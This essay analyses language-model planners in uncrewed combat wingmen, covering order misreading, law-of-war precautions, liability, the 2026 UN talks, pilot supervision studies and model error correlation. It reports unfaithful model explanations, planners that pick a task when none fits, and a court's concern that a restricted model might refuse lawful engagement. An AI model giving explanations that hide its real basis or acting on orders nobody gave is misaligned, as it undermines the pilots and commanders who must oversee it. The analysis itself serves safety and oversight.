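The software now has to decide what "take care of" means, which contacts form the group, and which one to deal with first. The Beihang model would have to pick a task from its list. The list has no task for guarding the pilot, so the model might well choose "Launch missiles towards target X". Something other than the model has to fill in X. If a line of code does this by picking the clearest radar track, it could easily pick the slow aircraft, because large aircraft tend to reflect more radar energy than fighters.

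The wingman turns towards the slow aircraft and asks for permission to launch at target 3. If the pilot notices the number, he refuses, and the authorisation step has worked. But he may assume that target 3 is one of the fighters he was talking about, and approve. The record will then show an order, a matching task and a valid permission, even though nobody decided to attack that aircraft rather than the fighters.

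The wingman would not need to request approval to fire on the slow aircraft if it had advance permission for the area and the aircraft fitted the description of permitted targets. Under a general order with no approval step, the model would also have decided that the pilot wanted an attack.

Nobody in this example chose to give software that power. The engineers wrote a program to match phrases with tasks. The commander accepted the aircraft on the understanding that the pilot allocates targets, and the pilot thought he had. But his order was incomplete, and the wingman's software filled in the missing part because it had to return something.

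Human wingmen also interpret orders, and some have shot at the wrong aircraft. But unlike the Beihang model, they can ask "which group?" and have their own legal duty not to attack aircraft they know to be civilian.

The simplest remedy is to stop the model from choosing the target. The pilot would touch the contact on his display, and ordinary code would attach its number to the order. If an order seemed to call for an attack but had no contact number, the wingman would prompt the pilot instead of launching. The request for permission should also show the pilot's original words, the wingman's interpretation of them and whether anyone has identified the target. This would add a tap and perhaps a few seconds, which the pilot can usually spare at long range.

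### The duty to take precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people to take precautions, specifically "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

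The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a similar standard through customary law and its military manual, as Davit Khachatryan explains in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025). He argues that wingmen could make this standard more demanding for pilots.

His argument starts from the word "feasible". Legally, an attacker is judged by the information reasonably available to him at the time, and a pilot who is dodging missiles has little chance to gather any. A wingman that flies ahead can draw fire, extend sensor range and take over routine work, which gives the pilot time to compare sensor readings, look for civilians and call off the attack. This also raises what he is legally expected to do. A mistake that would have been excusable in the confusion may now count as a lack of diligence, and so may a failure to notice that a wingman's sensors have started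 to give bad data.

This argument is weak because it assumes that pilots will keep the time AI saves them. An air force can use that time to attack faster or to give each pilot more aircraft. NDTV describes an American doctrine in which AI would shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations", which suggests that the time would be used this way. A pilot with twice as much help but twice as many decisions has no more time for each one. No more is feasible for him than before, so the standard need not rise.

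Khachatryan partly anticipates this. He writes that the benefit depends on design, training and legal review, and that those who claim it should prove it in trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic. He could also answer, though he does not develop the point, that Article 57 covers the people who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. A commander who uses the wingmen to speed everything up has chosen a method of attack and must justify that choice. The argument therefore seems stronger against commanders than against an overloaded pilot.

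It also fits attacks on the ground better than air combat. The detailed duties in Article 57 mainly protect civilians on land. For operations in the air, a separate paragraph requires "all reasonable precautions", which is usually read as slightly less strict than "everything feasible". This matters because the first American uncrewed wingmen are to carry air-to-air weapons. An airliner in flight is still a civilian object, but there would be more room for legal dispute over how much checking the pilot had to do before firing.

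Because of the duty to cancel, Khachatryan wants designers to guarantee how quickly an override takes effect, even under jamming. This is a legal reason, in addition to the practical one, for a cancel button that bypasses the language model.

### A lawful order and an unlawful attack

Suppose the slow aircraft was an airliner, and the pilot approved the launch because he thought target 3 was a fighter. His original order was lawful, but he then approved an attack he had not ordered.

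A court could not easily convict the pilot of a war crime, because such crimes generally require intent or knowledge and he believed he was attacking a fighter. His air force could discipline him for carelessness, especially if the request had plainly marked the target as unidentified. If he had approved attacks across the whole area in advance, he would not have seen a request, and any fault would lie in the limits he set.

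Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented or punished. But a program cannot commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the pilot's commander to answer for. Khachatryan compares a pilot's supervision of a wingman to the "effective control" that this doctrine requires, but acknowledges that machines are not legal agents. A commander who knew that the software guessed at targets could still be at fault for deploying it.

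The engineers who made the code pick the clearest track were far from the attack and did not intend to harm anyone. A civil claim against their company would also be difficult in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from such claims if they build equipment to precise specifications approved by the government and warn it of the dangers they know about. The developer of a general-purpose language model that another firm had adapted for the aircraft would be even further removed from the attack.

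A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States paid compensation under a 1996 settlement but did not accept legal liability. The captain had authorised the launch himself, so a human decision to fire did not prevent the mistake, but investigators could at least question the people who had misread the data.

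With a language model between the order and the attack, investigators would need other evidence. Khachatryan proposes tamper-evident records of the software version, the sensor data the pilot saw, the times of any warnings, and human overrides. For a language-model planner, the record should also include the pilot's exact words, the full prompt and the model's answer. An air force can also name, beforehand, the officer who approves the list of orders that may lead to an attack. If a bad rule then turns an order into an attack, that officer can explain why they accepted the rule.

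### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair said the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The experts left open whether the eventual rules would be binding.

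The draft's phrase for human control, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", was a compromise that combined American and campaigners' terms. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, reports that at talks early in the year one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for such judgement and control or for meaningful human control.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Diplomats cited in InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026) said that some formal sessions were also cancelled because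 Russia objected to the procedure. The states agreed only to keep working on possible rules until 2028, without deciding whether these would be binding.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for one year of negotiations on a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The campaign Stop Killer Robots wants to ban those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The Red Cross also wants binding rules, and in 2021 it recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation. A wingman that attacks aircraft would probably be limited rather than banned, and those limits closely resemble the conditions a pilot would need to set on advance permission to fire.

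The United States has long maintained that existing law already covers these weapons and that countries can apply it through national reviews. China's position is less clear. Khaama Press does not name it among the opponents in November. In papers to the talks in 2018 and 2022, China supported a ban, but only on weapons that, among other features, act without any human control and that nobody can stop once they have started. A wingman that its pilot can recall would fall outside that definition even if it chose its own targets.

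InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers suggest moving the negotiations out of the consensus system. States did this for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and both treaties have over a hundred members, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could strengthen the norm without binding most of the countries building advanced uncrewed combat jets.

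### What model developers allow

Without new international rules, the companies that make language models can set their own limits on use, but customers may object. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to permit their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

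On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", because Anthropic had trained restrictions into the model that had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling because it would keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command.

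Anthropic refused mainly because AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also argued that the government was punishing it for its views on safety. A federal judge in San Francisco accepted this claim in August, when she struck down a parallel designation under another law, but the Washington court later rejected it. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the supply-chain law against sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly limits its product.

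Both sides raise valid concerns about the reliability of an uncrewed wingman. A planner that refuses a lawful order during combat could put the pilot in danger. But a model without contractual restrictions can also misread an order or return nonsense, so removing the restrictions would not make it dependable. Anthropic's objection is strongest where the model chooses targets, and much weaker where the pilot designates every target and the model only matches orders to tasks.

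Other developers have become more willing to work with the department. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use from its public terms in January 2024 but kept its ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In May 2026 both were among eight companies that agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Public terms do not show what a classified contract permits, and these agreements do not show that any of the models may direct a weapon.

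A company that accepts "all lawful uses" lets the government set the limit on autonomous weapons. Neither American law nor the law of war bans these weapons as such, so in practice much of the limit comes from Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. A company that forbids "fully autonomous weapons" sets its own limit, but the phrase leaves unclear whether it covers a wingman with advance permission to attack within an area. The company would also have trouble enforcing the limit, because a planner that runs on board sends nothing back to its developer, and an air force could switch from permission for each shot to permission for an area by changing a setting.

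## What one pilot can supervise

Asking the pilot to approve every shot is a safeguard only if he has enough attention left to judge each request. In a single-seat fighter he also has to fly, manage his own sensors and avoid being shot down. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich have spent more than a decade studying whether one pilot can lead several uncrewed aircraft. Their results are mostly encouraging, but in their most detailed experiment the simulated wingmen never malfunctioned.

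### Three uncrewed jets and a single seat

*Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents for Coordination* (Gangl, Lettl and Schulte, 2013) describes a simulator in which a fighter pilot led up to three uncrewed jets. The pilot gave the team one objective, and software on the jets divided the work. An assistant program in the cockpit showed how the pilot's tasks depended on the jets' tasks. If the pilot overlooked a conflict, the program gave a warning, and if the pilot still did nothing, it took over part of the work. In preliminary trials, German Air Force pilots completed every mission without losing an uncrewed jet and rated their workload as manageable. The paper does not give the ratings or the number of pilots.

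*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021), a later paper from the same institute, reports that in experiments so much autonomy made the team harder to control and the pilots complacent. It also weakened the pilots' situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. A low workload rating can hide this problem, because a pilot who has stopped following his team has less to do.

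Heilemann and colleagues therefore let the pilot choose how much to delegate. He could assign a task to the whole team, to one aircraft, or to a specific place in that aircraft's schedule. Conventional planning software, not a language model, worked out the rest. Eight experienced German aircrew tried this approach with three uncrewed jets and compared it with scheduling everything by hand.

The planner shortened the average time to assign a task by only 0.9 seconds. That figure excludes assignments that took more than 20 seconds, most of which came from manual scheduling, so it probably understates the benefit. Giving a complicated job to the whole team saved an average of 9.5 seconds compared with dividing it up by hand.

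The participants made three planning errors by hand and two with the planner. They took about 180 seconds to find and correct an error by hand, but about 20 with the planner, which flagged the conflict. Five errors are too few for a reliable comparison. Still, opponents in the Beihang scenario would come about 113 km closer in 180 seconds. The planner can detect only conflicts with rules that engineers have given it, so it would not detect the error if a language model misunderstood an order and produced a workable schedule for the wrong task.

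Each participant then flew six full missions of varying difficulty and completed them all, and nobody reported feeling overwhelmed. But the simulator automated much of the radar work, and the autopilot flew more than 70 per cent of the time. Heilemann and colleagues compare guiding the wingmen from this cockpit to working at a ground control station. They concede that assigning tasks may take too long when time is critical. Their results support giving a few wingmen to a pilot whose own jet needs little attention, which is not yet the case for an F-22 pilot using a tablet.

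### When the pilot stops checking

People who work with a reliable automated aid tend to miss problems it doesn't report and to follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both effects in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, in students doing a simple simulated flying task. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong recommendations, about 65 per cent of responses followed them, even though reliable instruments contradicted them. Fighter pilots have far more training than these students but also a heavier workload.

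The crews in Munich trusted the uncrewed aircraft so much that they kept monitoring to a minimum. Heilemann and colleagues count this trust as a success. It was reasonable in a simulator where the aircraft did not fail, but the study does not show whether the crews would have noticed a wingman flying to the wrong place. The researchers recommend adding failures to future studies.

The crews' corrections are not reassuring either, because they show only that pilots notice unwanted work of their own. When the crews gave tasks to the whole team, the planner distributed 105 individual tasks, and the crews moved nine to another aircraft. In all nine cases, the planner had given the task to the crewed fighter and the pilot didn't want to do it himself. Nobody moved a task from one uncrewed aircraft to another. Heilemann and colleagues nevertheless take the corrections as evidence that pilots can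 identify the planner's wrong decisions.

Another Munich experiment tested whether pilots knew where their drones were. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025), five military helicopter pilots assigned tasks to as many as seven simulated drones. The pilots occasionally received a message to look at a particular drone, and cameras measured how long their eyes took to find it. The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four and 0.67 with seven.

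Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots' awareness appeared to decline with more than two drones, but the evidence for this limit is weak. The differences were not statistically significant, and the pilots did nearly as well with four drones as with two. The researchers also added drones during the session, so the pilots had more practice when they had more drones. The paper lists 59 response times without explaining why there are more than the 40 expected from five pilots with eight requests each. None of the pilots was flying during the test, so the limit for a pilot in flight could be lower.

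The eye movements showed that a pilot who had lost track of a drone sometimes looked first at a different one, often the one he had dealt with most recently. In combat, the same confusion could lead him to send an order to the wrong wingman or approve a request he thought came from another aircraft. Highlighting an aircraft on the map whenever it requests permission would be a simple precaution.

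### How many wingmen a pilot has time for

The number of aircraft matters less than how often each one needs the pilot. Robotics researchers use a simple estimate called fan-out. With an extra term for a pilot who has other work, it becomes:

N = s × (F + I) / I

N is the number of aircraft the pilot can direct. I is the time he needs for each exchange with one of them, F is the time that aircraft can then fly without him, and s is the share of his time he can spare for the wingmen.

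If an exchange takes 10 seconds and a wingman can then operate alone for 60, an operator with no other work could direct seven aircraft. A fighter pilot who can spare a quarter of his time could direct 1.75, slightly fewer than the two wingmen per pilot that the American fleet plans imply. If a fight reduces the 60 seconds to 20, the number falls to 0.75, so he could not properly direct even one.

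These inputs are illustrative, and the formula overestimates N because it spreads the exchanges evenly over time. Two wingmen that detect the same enemy will probably need permission at the same moment. A capable language-model planner could increase N by letting each aircraft fly longer between orders, but a mistake could then also go unnoticed for longer.

### Tablet, built-in display or voice

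Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, has flown in a jet with a tablet for commanding another aircraft. "It was really hard to fly the airplane," he said on a podcast, let alone manage its weapons and keep track of the other aircraft. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes him and John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, who said a touch-based interface might be the fastest way to start experimenting but not the final arrangement. Both companies have developed such controls, which makes their doubts more credible.

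SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that the F-22 flight of February 2026 used a more seamless interface in place of the tablet. But that interface, Autonodyne's Bashi, is tablet software, so the pilot probably still had a tablet to manage. In the later F-35 demonstration by General Atomics, the pilot sent commands from a cockpit tablet while the F-35 was on the ground, so the test could not show whether he would have coped in the air.

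The Munich simulator had a large built-in touchscreen with a map and a timeline of every aircraft's tasks. The pilot touched a target or an area, chose an action from a ring-shaped menu, adjusted the settings and placed the task on the timeline. The timeline had no slot for the task on an aircraft without the necessary sensor, so he could not assign it there by mistake. The built-in screen is better than a separate tablet, but the pilot still has to look down and use a hand.

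A helmet display would let the pilot keep looking outside. Warner, reporting for Stars and Stripes, describes a mock-up of a helmet called Project Intuity, which the British company BAE Systems showed in July 2026. The helmet is meant to filter the information from several aircraft and show the pilot the most important part. The filter would therefore partly determine what he can know. If it hid the label "unidentified" on a target to reduce clutter, he would not see the best reason to refuse a launch.

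Voice control leaves the pilot's hands and eyes free. Eurofighter pilots can already operate some cockpit functions by speaking commands from a fixed vocabulary, though they cannot release weapons this way. Shillig and colleagues leave open whether voice control would improve a pilot's awareness of several drones. Speaking could leave more visual attention for the map, but a pilot who no longer touches an aircraft's symbol might remember its position less well.

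Speaking freely would let the pilot give an order that no menu contains, such as "stay north of the river until the tanker has left", but it also creates more opportunities for error. A pilot speaks through an oxygen mask in a noisy cockpit, and breathes hard in a tight turn. If the software recognised each word correctly 98 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong word in the 13-word Beihang order would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.98¹³). Many such errors would be harmless, and a language model could correct some from context, for example by changing "hiding" to "heading". Context doesn't help if the software transcribes "target two" as "target three", because both orders make sense.

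A read-back can catch such errors, but it takes time. If the order and the read-back take five seconds each and the pilot's confirmation takes one, the opponents in the Beihang scenario get about 7 km closer before the wingman acts. Routine orders could take effect during the read-back, since the pilot can still correct a patrol that starts in the wrong direction, but an attack has to wait for the pilot's confirmation.

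If a wingman only repeats "take care of the northern group", the pilot knows that it received the order but not what it is about to do. "Following targets 1 and 2, not firing" is more useful because it states the planned action, and it is just as short. The pilot also has to listen to the reply, which is hard to guarantee when someone else is talking on the radio.

CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a civil version of this exchange on a small Cessna. Software from Merlin Labs processed spoken instructions from a mock air traffic controller and replied in a synthetic voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft turned to its new course. Giving permission with one word is quick, but it could easily become a habit, particularly for a pilot who has to repeat it for several aircraft.

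### The Stanford cockpit assistant

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an AI assistant that helps pilots handle emergencies in their own aircraft. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes iPad software that searches checklists and manuals and returns guidance within seconds. Like the Brazilian MATE, it uses retrieval-augmented generation.

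Twenty-four test-pilot students flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without, so that researchers could measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026, and no paper reporting them appears to have come out by early December. Mykel Kochenderfer, who has a stake in the project because his laboratory developed the assistant, told CNN that such systems could be a very promising way to improve safety, but that the industry still had a long way to go.

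If every pilot flew without the assistant first, practice could explain an improvement in the second scenario, and Beach does not describe how the researchers dealt with this. An improvement also might not carry over to one pilot supervising wingmen, because the Learjet 25 has a two-pilot cockpit and finding the right checklist is a different job.

The most useful result for wingmen would be how often the pilots noticed bad advice. Capt. Jorge Cervantes, a member of the test team, said the flights helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. The scoring also matters, because an assistant can save time by leaving out a step. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language models in a simulated cockpit, uses a "safety-gated" success rate based on goals and safety constraints from the aircraft's handbook. An experiment with pilots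 could also count a fast but unsafe response as a failure.

### A manual for aircraft that surprise their pilots

Maj. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, argues that pilots need new rules for judging unexpected behaviour, which existing procedures treat as a malfunction. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, he points out that an agent, by which he means software that finds its own solutions, can do something both unexpected and correct. If pilots stop every unexpected action, the Air Force will have paid for autonomy it doesn't use. He proposes a manual for supervising agents, which would apply to every aircraft with the same software.

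The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot can easily adjust the route, but an agent might fly through it to cover more ground. For an agent trained on one kind of mission in a rectangular area, a different mission in a rectangle might be easier than the same mission in an irregular area. Simulator tests would show how reliably the agent performs each task, and operators would compare the day's conditions with those in its training. For a language-model planner, the ratings would also have to cover the wording of orders, since a different phrase can make an easy task hard.

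The manual's difficulty ratings would also depend on how much attention the pilot has to spare. According to Search, one person could manage perhaps hundreds of aircraft on patrols in fixed areas, but only one if he had to land it with a joystick. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to send one command every five minutes. If each of two wingmen needed a command in that time, the task would be rated as harder, and a commander could see before take-off that the pilot wouldn't have time to command both.

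This is a sensible way to decide which tasks to delegate. Judging whether a surprising action is sound during a flight is much harder. On the first live flight of the software in one of these aircraft, the agent had to stay within an area and made an inappropriate turn. Search commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision, as the traditional rule would have recommended. He also had an expert on call, which a combat pilot will not have. A better rule would let pilots tolerate surprises they can easily reverse, but tell them to intervene before assessing the surprise when a collision is possible.

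Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that people can catch every mistake by double-checking an AI system. "'Human-in-the-loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation," she says, because nobody can sift through the thousands of data points behind some outputs. She was discussing generative AI in military decision-making, not wingmen. For wingmen, her objection applies more to a target identification that software has assembled from several aircraft's sensors, which a pilot can't easily check, than to a wrong turn, which he can see on his map.

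*LeRAAT* (2025) describes a language-model adviser for pilots and names the pilots' final authority as a protection against advice the model invents. If Khlaaf is right, that authority protects pilots only from errors they can recognise.

Her objection strengthens Search's case for measuring reliability before a mission, since the pilot may be unable to judge it during one. But he cannot use a reliability figure to identify which request is wrong. If 99 requests in 100 are correct, a pilot who approves all of them without reading will be right 99 times but will approve the wrong one too. He will also get very little practice at refusing, so simulator training should include plausible requests that he ought to refuse, at a higher rate than he would meet in flight.

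### Whether an explanation helps

Gangl and colleagues wanted uncrewed aircraft to explain their actions aloud. In one mode of their design, the aircraft offers an explanation when its software calculates that the pilot needs one, and in another the pilot requests it. The explanations would answer questions such as "What am I doing?" and "Why am I doing this?" The researchers hoped to improve the pilot's understanding and build his trust, though more trust is an improvement only if the aircraft is trustworthy. They report no test of whether explanations had either effect.

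Experiments elsewhere have produced conflicting results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. When the system explained its answers, people were more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. But person and system together performed no better with explanations than when the system showed only its confidence.

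In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) studied a task closer to that of a pilot leading uncrewed aircraft. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles with help from a program that recommended plans, and its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants made better decisions when the program also showed its reasoning and uncertainty, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

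The results probably differ because Mercado's participants had other information, such as the commander's intentions, and could check the recommended plan against it. People doing Bansal's tasks had little beyond the text itself, so an explanation could work mainly as an argument for the answer. Neither group was flying, which is a common limitation in this research. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies, which found that most were laboratory work with limited relevance to real operations.

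A language model's explanation may also not reflect how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, including when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible reasoning that did not mention the pattern. Those models are old, but the German target-assignment study also printed an explanation that didn't match its list.

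When a pilot receives a request to launch, he needs facts about the target more than the model's reasons. The explanation "Target 3 is hostile because it is flying with two enemy fighters" sounds convincing, but it would have supported the mistake in the example of the northern group. "Target 3, unidentified, slower than the other two, not named in your order" gives him grounds to refuse. Ordinary code can take these facts directly from the sensor data and the stored order, so the model doesn't need to generate an explanation. A simulator study could easily test whether pilots refuse more wrong requests when given the facts than when given the model's explanation or only the target number.

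## What happens when the situation is not in the plan

A pilot can refuse a bad request from the uncrewed wingman, but many errors occur without the wingman asking for his approval. If no task on its list matches his words, the wingman may start one that nobody ordered. It may also act on false data while his display shows an ordinary search. If the link has failed, he may see nothing, and the aircraft's behaviour then depends on choices that engineers made before take-off.

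### An order that fits no task

The Beihang prompt always requires the closest match, so even an order with no counterpart in the library produces a task. "Stay between me and the tanker" might become formation flying, which would do little harm, but "Keep those two busy" might become a missile launch.

Models don't use a "none of these" option reliably, so adding one to the list is only a partial fix. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice mathematics questions and told nine models to abstain if no option was valid. They deducted a point for a wrong choice and nothing for abstaining. The models still picked a wrong option in 9.9 to 52.2 per cent of cases. They did so even on questions they had answered correctly every time the right option was there, so ignorance does not explain the errors. On those questions, an explicit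 warning that all the options might be wrong cut GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices from 23.5 to 12.8 per cent. Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference.

Robot planners have the same weakness, and their task is closer to a wingman's. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pictures of real scenes paired with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, such as handing over an object that wasn't there. The best model declined 39 per cent of them, and one built for robots declined 16.5 per cent. The models did worst on instructions that could refer to several objects, an ambiguity also found in a pilot's order to "take care of the northern group". They declined only 2.6 per cent of those instructions.

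In a smaller test, telling the models that they were allowed to abstain raised the robot model's abstention rate from 18.2 to 90.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4 to 88.3 per cent. But the models were supposed to decline every instruction in the benchmark, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The main results don't show how many sensible orders the improved models would also refuse, and a pilot would soon tire of an aircraft that questioned every order.

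Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, offer a way to decide when a question is worth asking. Their planner chooses among several possible actions plus "an option not listed here", and the software reads how probable the model considers each one. The threshold comes from a set of example orders with known answers:

1. For each of N examples, the software records a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
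2. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε. The threshold q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order.
3. For a new order, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. If more remain, it asks a person.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 5 per cent, q is the 381st lowest score. Suppose that score is 0.7, so the software keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gave "search" a probability of 0.9, the wingman would search. If it gave "search" 0.5 and "launch" 0.4, the wingman would ask which one the pilot meant. The wingman should also ask if only "an option not listed here" remained.

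This method (conformal prediction) guarantees that the right option is among those kept at least 95 per cent of the time, on average, however poor the model's probabilities are. A poor model just leads to more questions for the pilot. But the guarantee holds only if new orders come from the same mix of situations as the examples. An air force could collect examples in exercises, but a war would produce different orders, and the guarantee is weakest in situations nobody planned for. Errors could also average 5 per cent overall but be much more common among attack orders, so those need their own threshold.

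Asking the pilot a question takes about six seconds if the pilot replies in five, the message crosses the link twice, and the model then reads the clarified order. Opponents in the Beihang scenario would come about 3.8 km closer in that time. If the pilot could tap one of two options instead, the model would not need to read a clarified order. Several aircraft can also ask questions at the same time, because in a design such as *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) each robot assesses its own uncertainty.

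### Errors that multiply

The Beihang model must make at least six correct judgments to carry out a search order. It has to recognise that the order is for its own aircraft, pick the task, and decide when each of the four subtasks has ended. If each judgment is right 99 times in 100 and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent. The two wingmen in the experiment needed up to 50 judgments between them, not counting repeated checks, and the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent.

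*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reverses this calculation to find how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model can complete about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9 per cent this rises to 693 steps. A small improvement in accuracy therefore matters much more for a long task than for a single question.

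The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Neither assumption fits the Beihang wingman's repeated checks on whether a climb has ended. A wrong "continue" is nearly harmless because the next check can correct it. A wrong "stop" ends the climb for good, and each additional check gives the model another chance to make that error.

A model's earlier errors can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best of the open models in this test was more likely than not to have made a mistake by the fifteenth turn. When the researchers planted false totals in the record of previous turns, the models made more new mistakes.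 Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, but reasoning takes time that a wingman may not have.

The Beihang software stores every question and answer in a dialogue history, and each wingman uses a single chat session. If the software includes that history in the prompt, one wrong answer could make another more likely. Each question already contains all the information the model needs, so the designers could start a new session for each one, which would also shorten the prompt.

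### Why a second opinion may repeat the first

Engineers often guard against random errors by asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This would achieve almost nothing in the Beihang design, because its model always picks the most probable next token and so nearly always gives the same answer. Letting the answers vary helps less than it would if errors were evenly spread, because wrong answers tend to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked models each question eight times. On two multiple-choice tests, two wrong answers to the same question matched 59 to 77 per cent of the time. Errors spread evenly across the wrong options would have matched 33 per cent of the time with four options and 11 per cent with ten.

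Longer plans have the same problem. In one comparison in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models planned sequences of software tools, and a vote selected the plan. When the researchers repeated the procedure in 25 cases where a wrong plan had won, the same plan won again in 24. Many of these wrong plans were valid in form but used the wrong tool or broke a dependency between steps. A wingman's software could accept such a plan even after checking its format and putting it to a vote.

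Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and accurate models did so more often than weak ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

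Several wingmen running one model could therefore fail together. Suppose each misreads one order in 100. If their errors were independent, two wingmen would both misread an order once in 10,000. But if an unusual phrase always misleads the model, both misread it every time it occurs, which could be up to once in 100 orders. The pilot would probably notice if one wingman turned north and the other south after the same order, but two aircraft making the same mistake look well coordinated. The Air Force's plan to choose one main software supplier could spread such a mistake across much of the fleet.

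Giving each wingman a different model is a partial remedy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that mixing leading commercial models with freely downloadable ones gave the most independent information. But the pilot would have to learn how two models behave, and the commercial ones may be too large to run on board.

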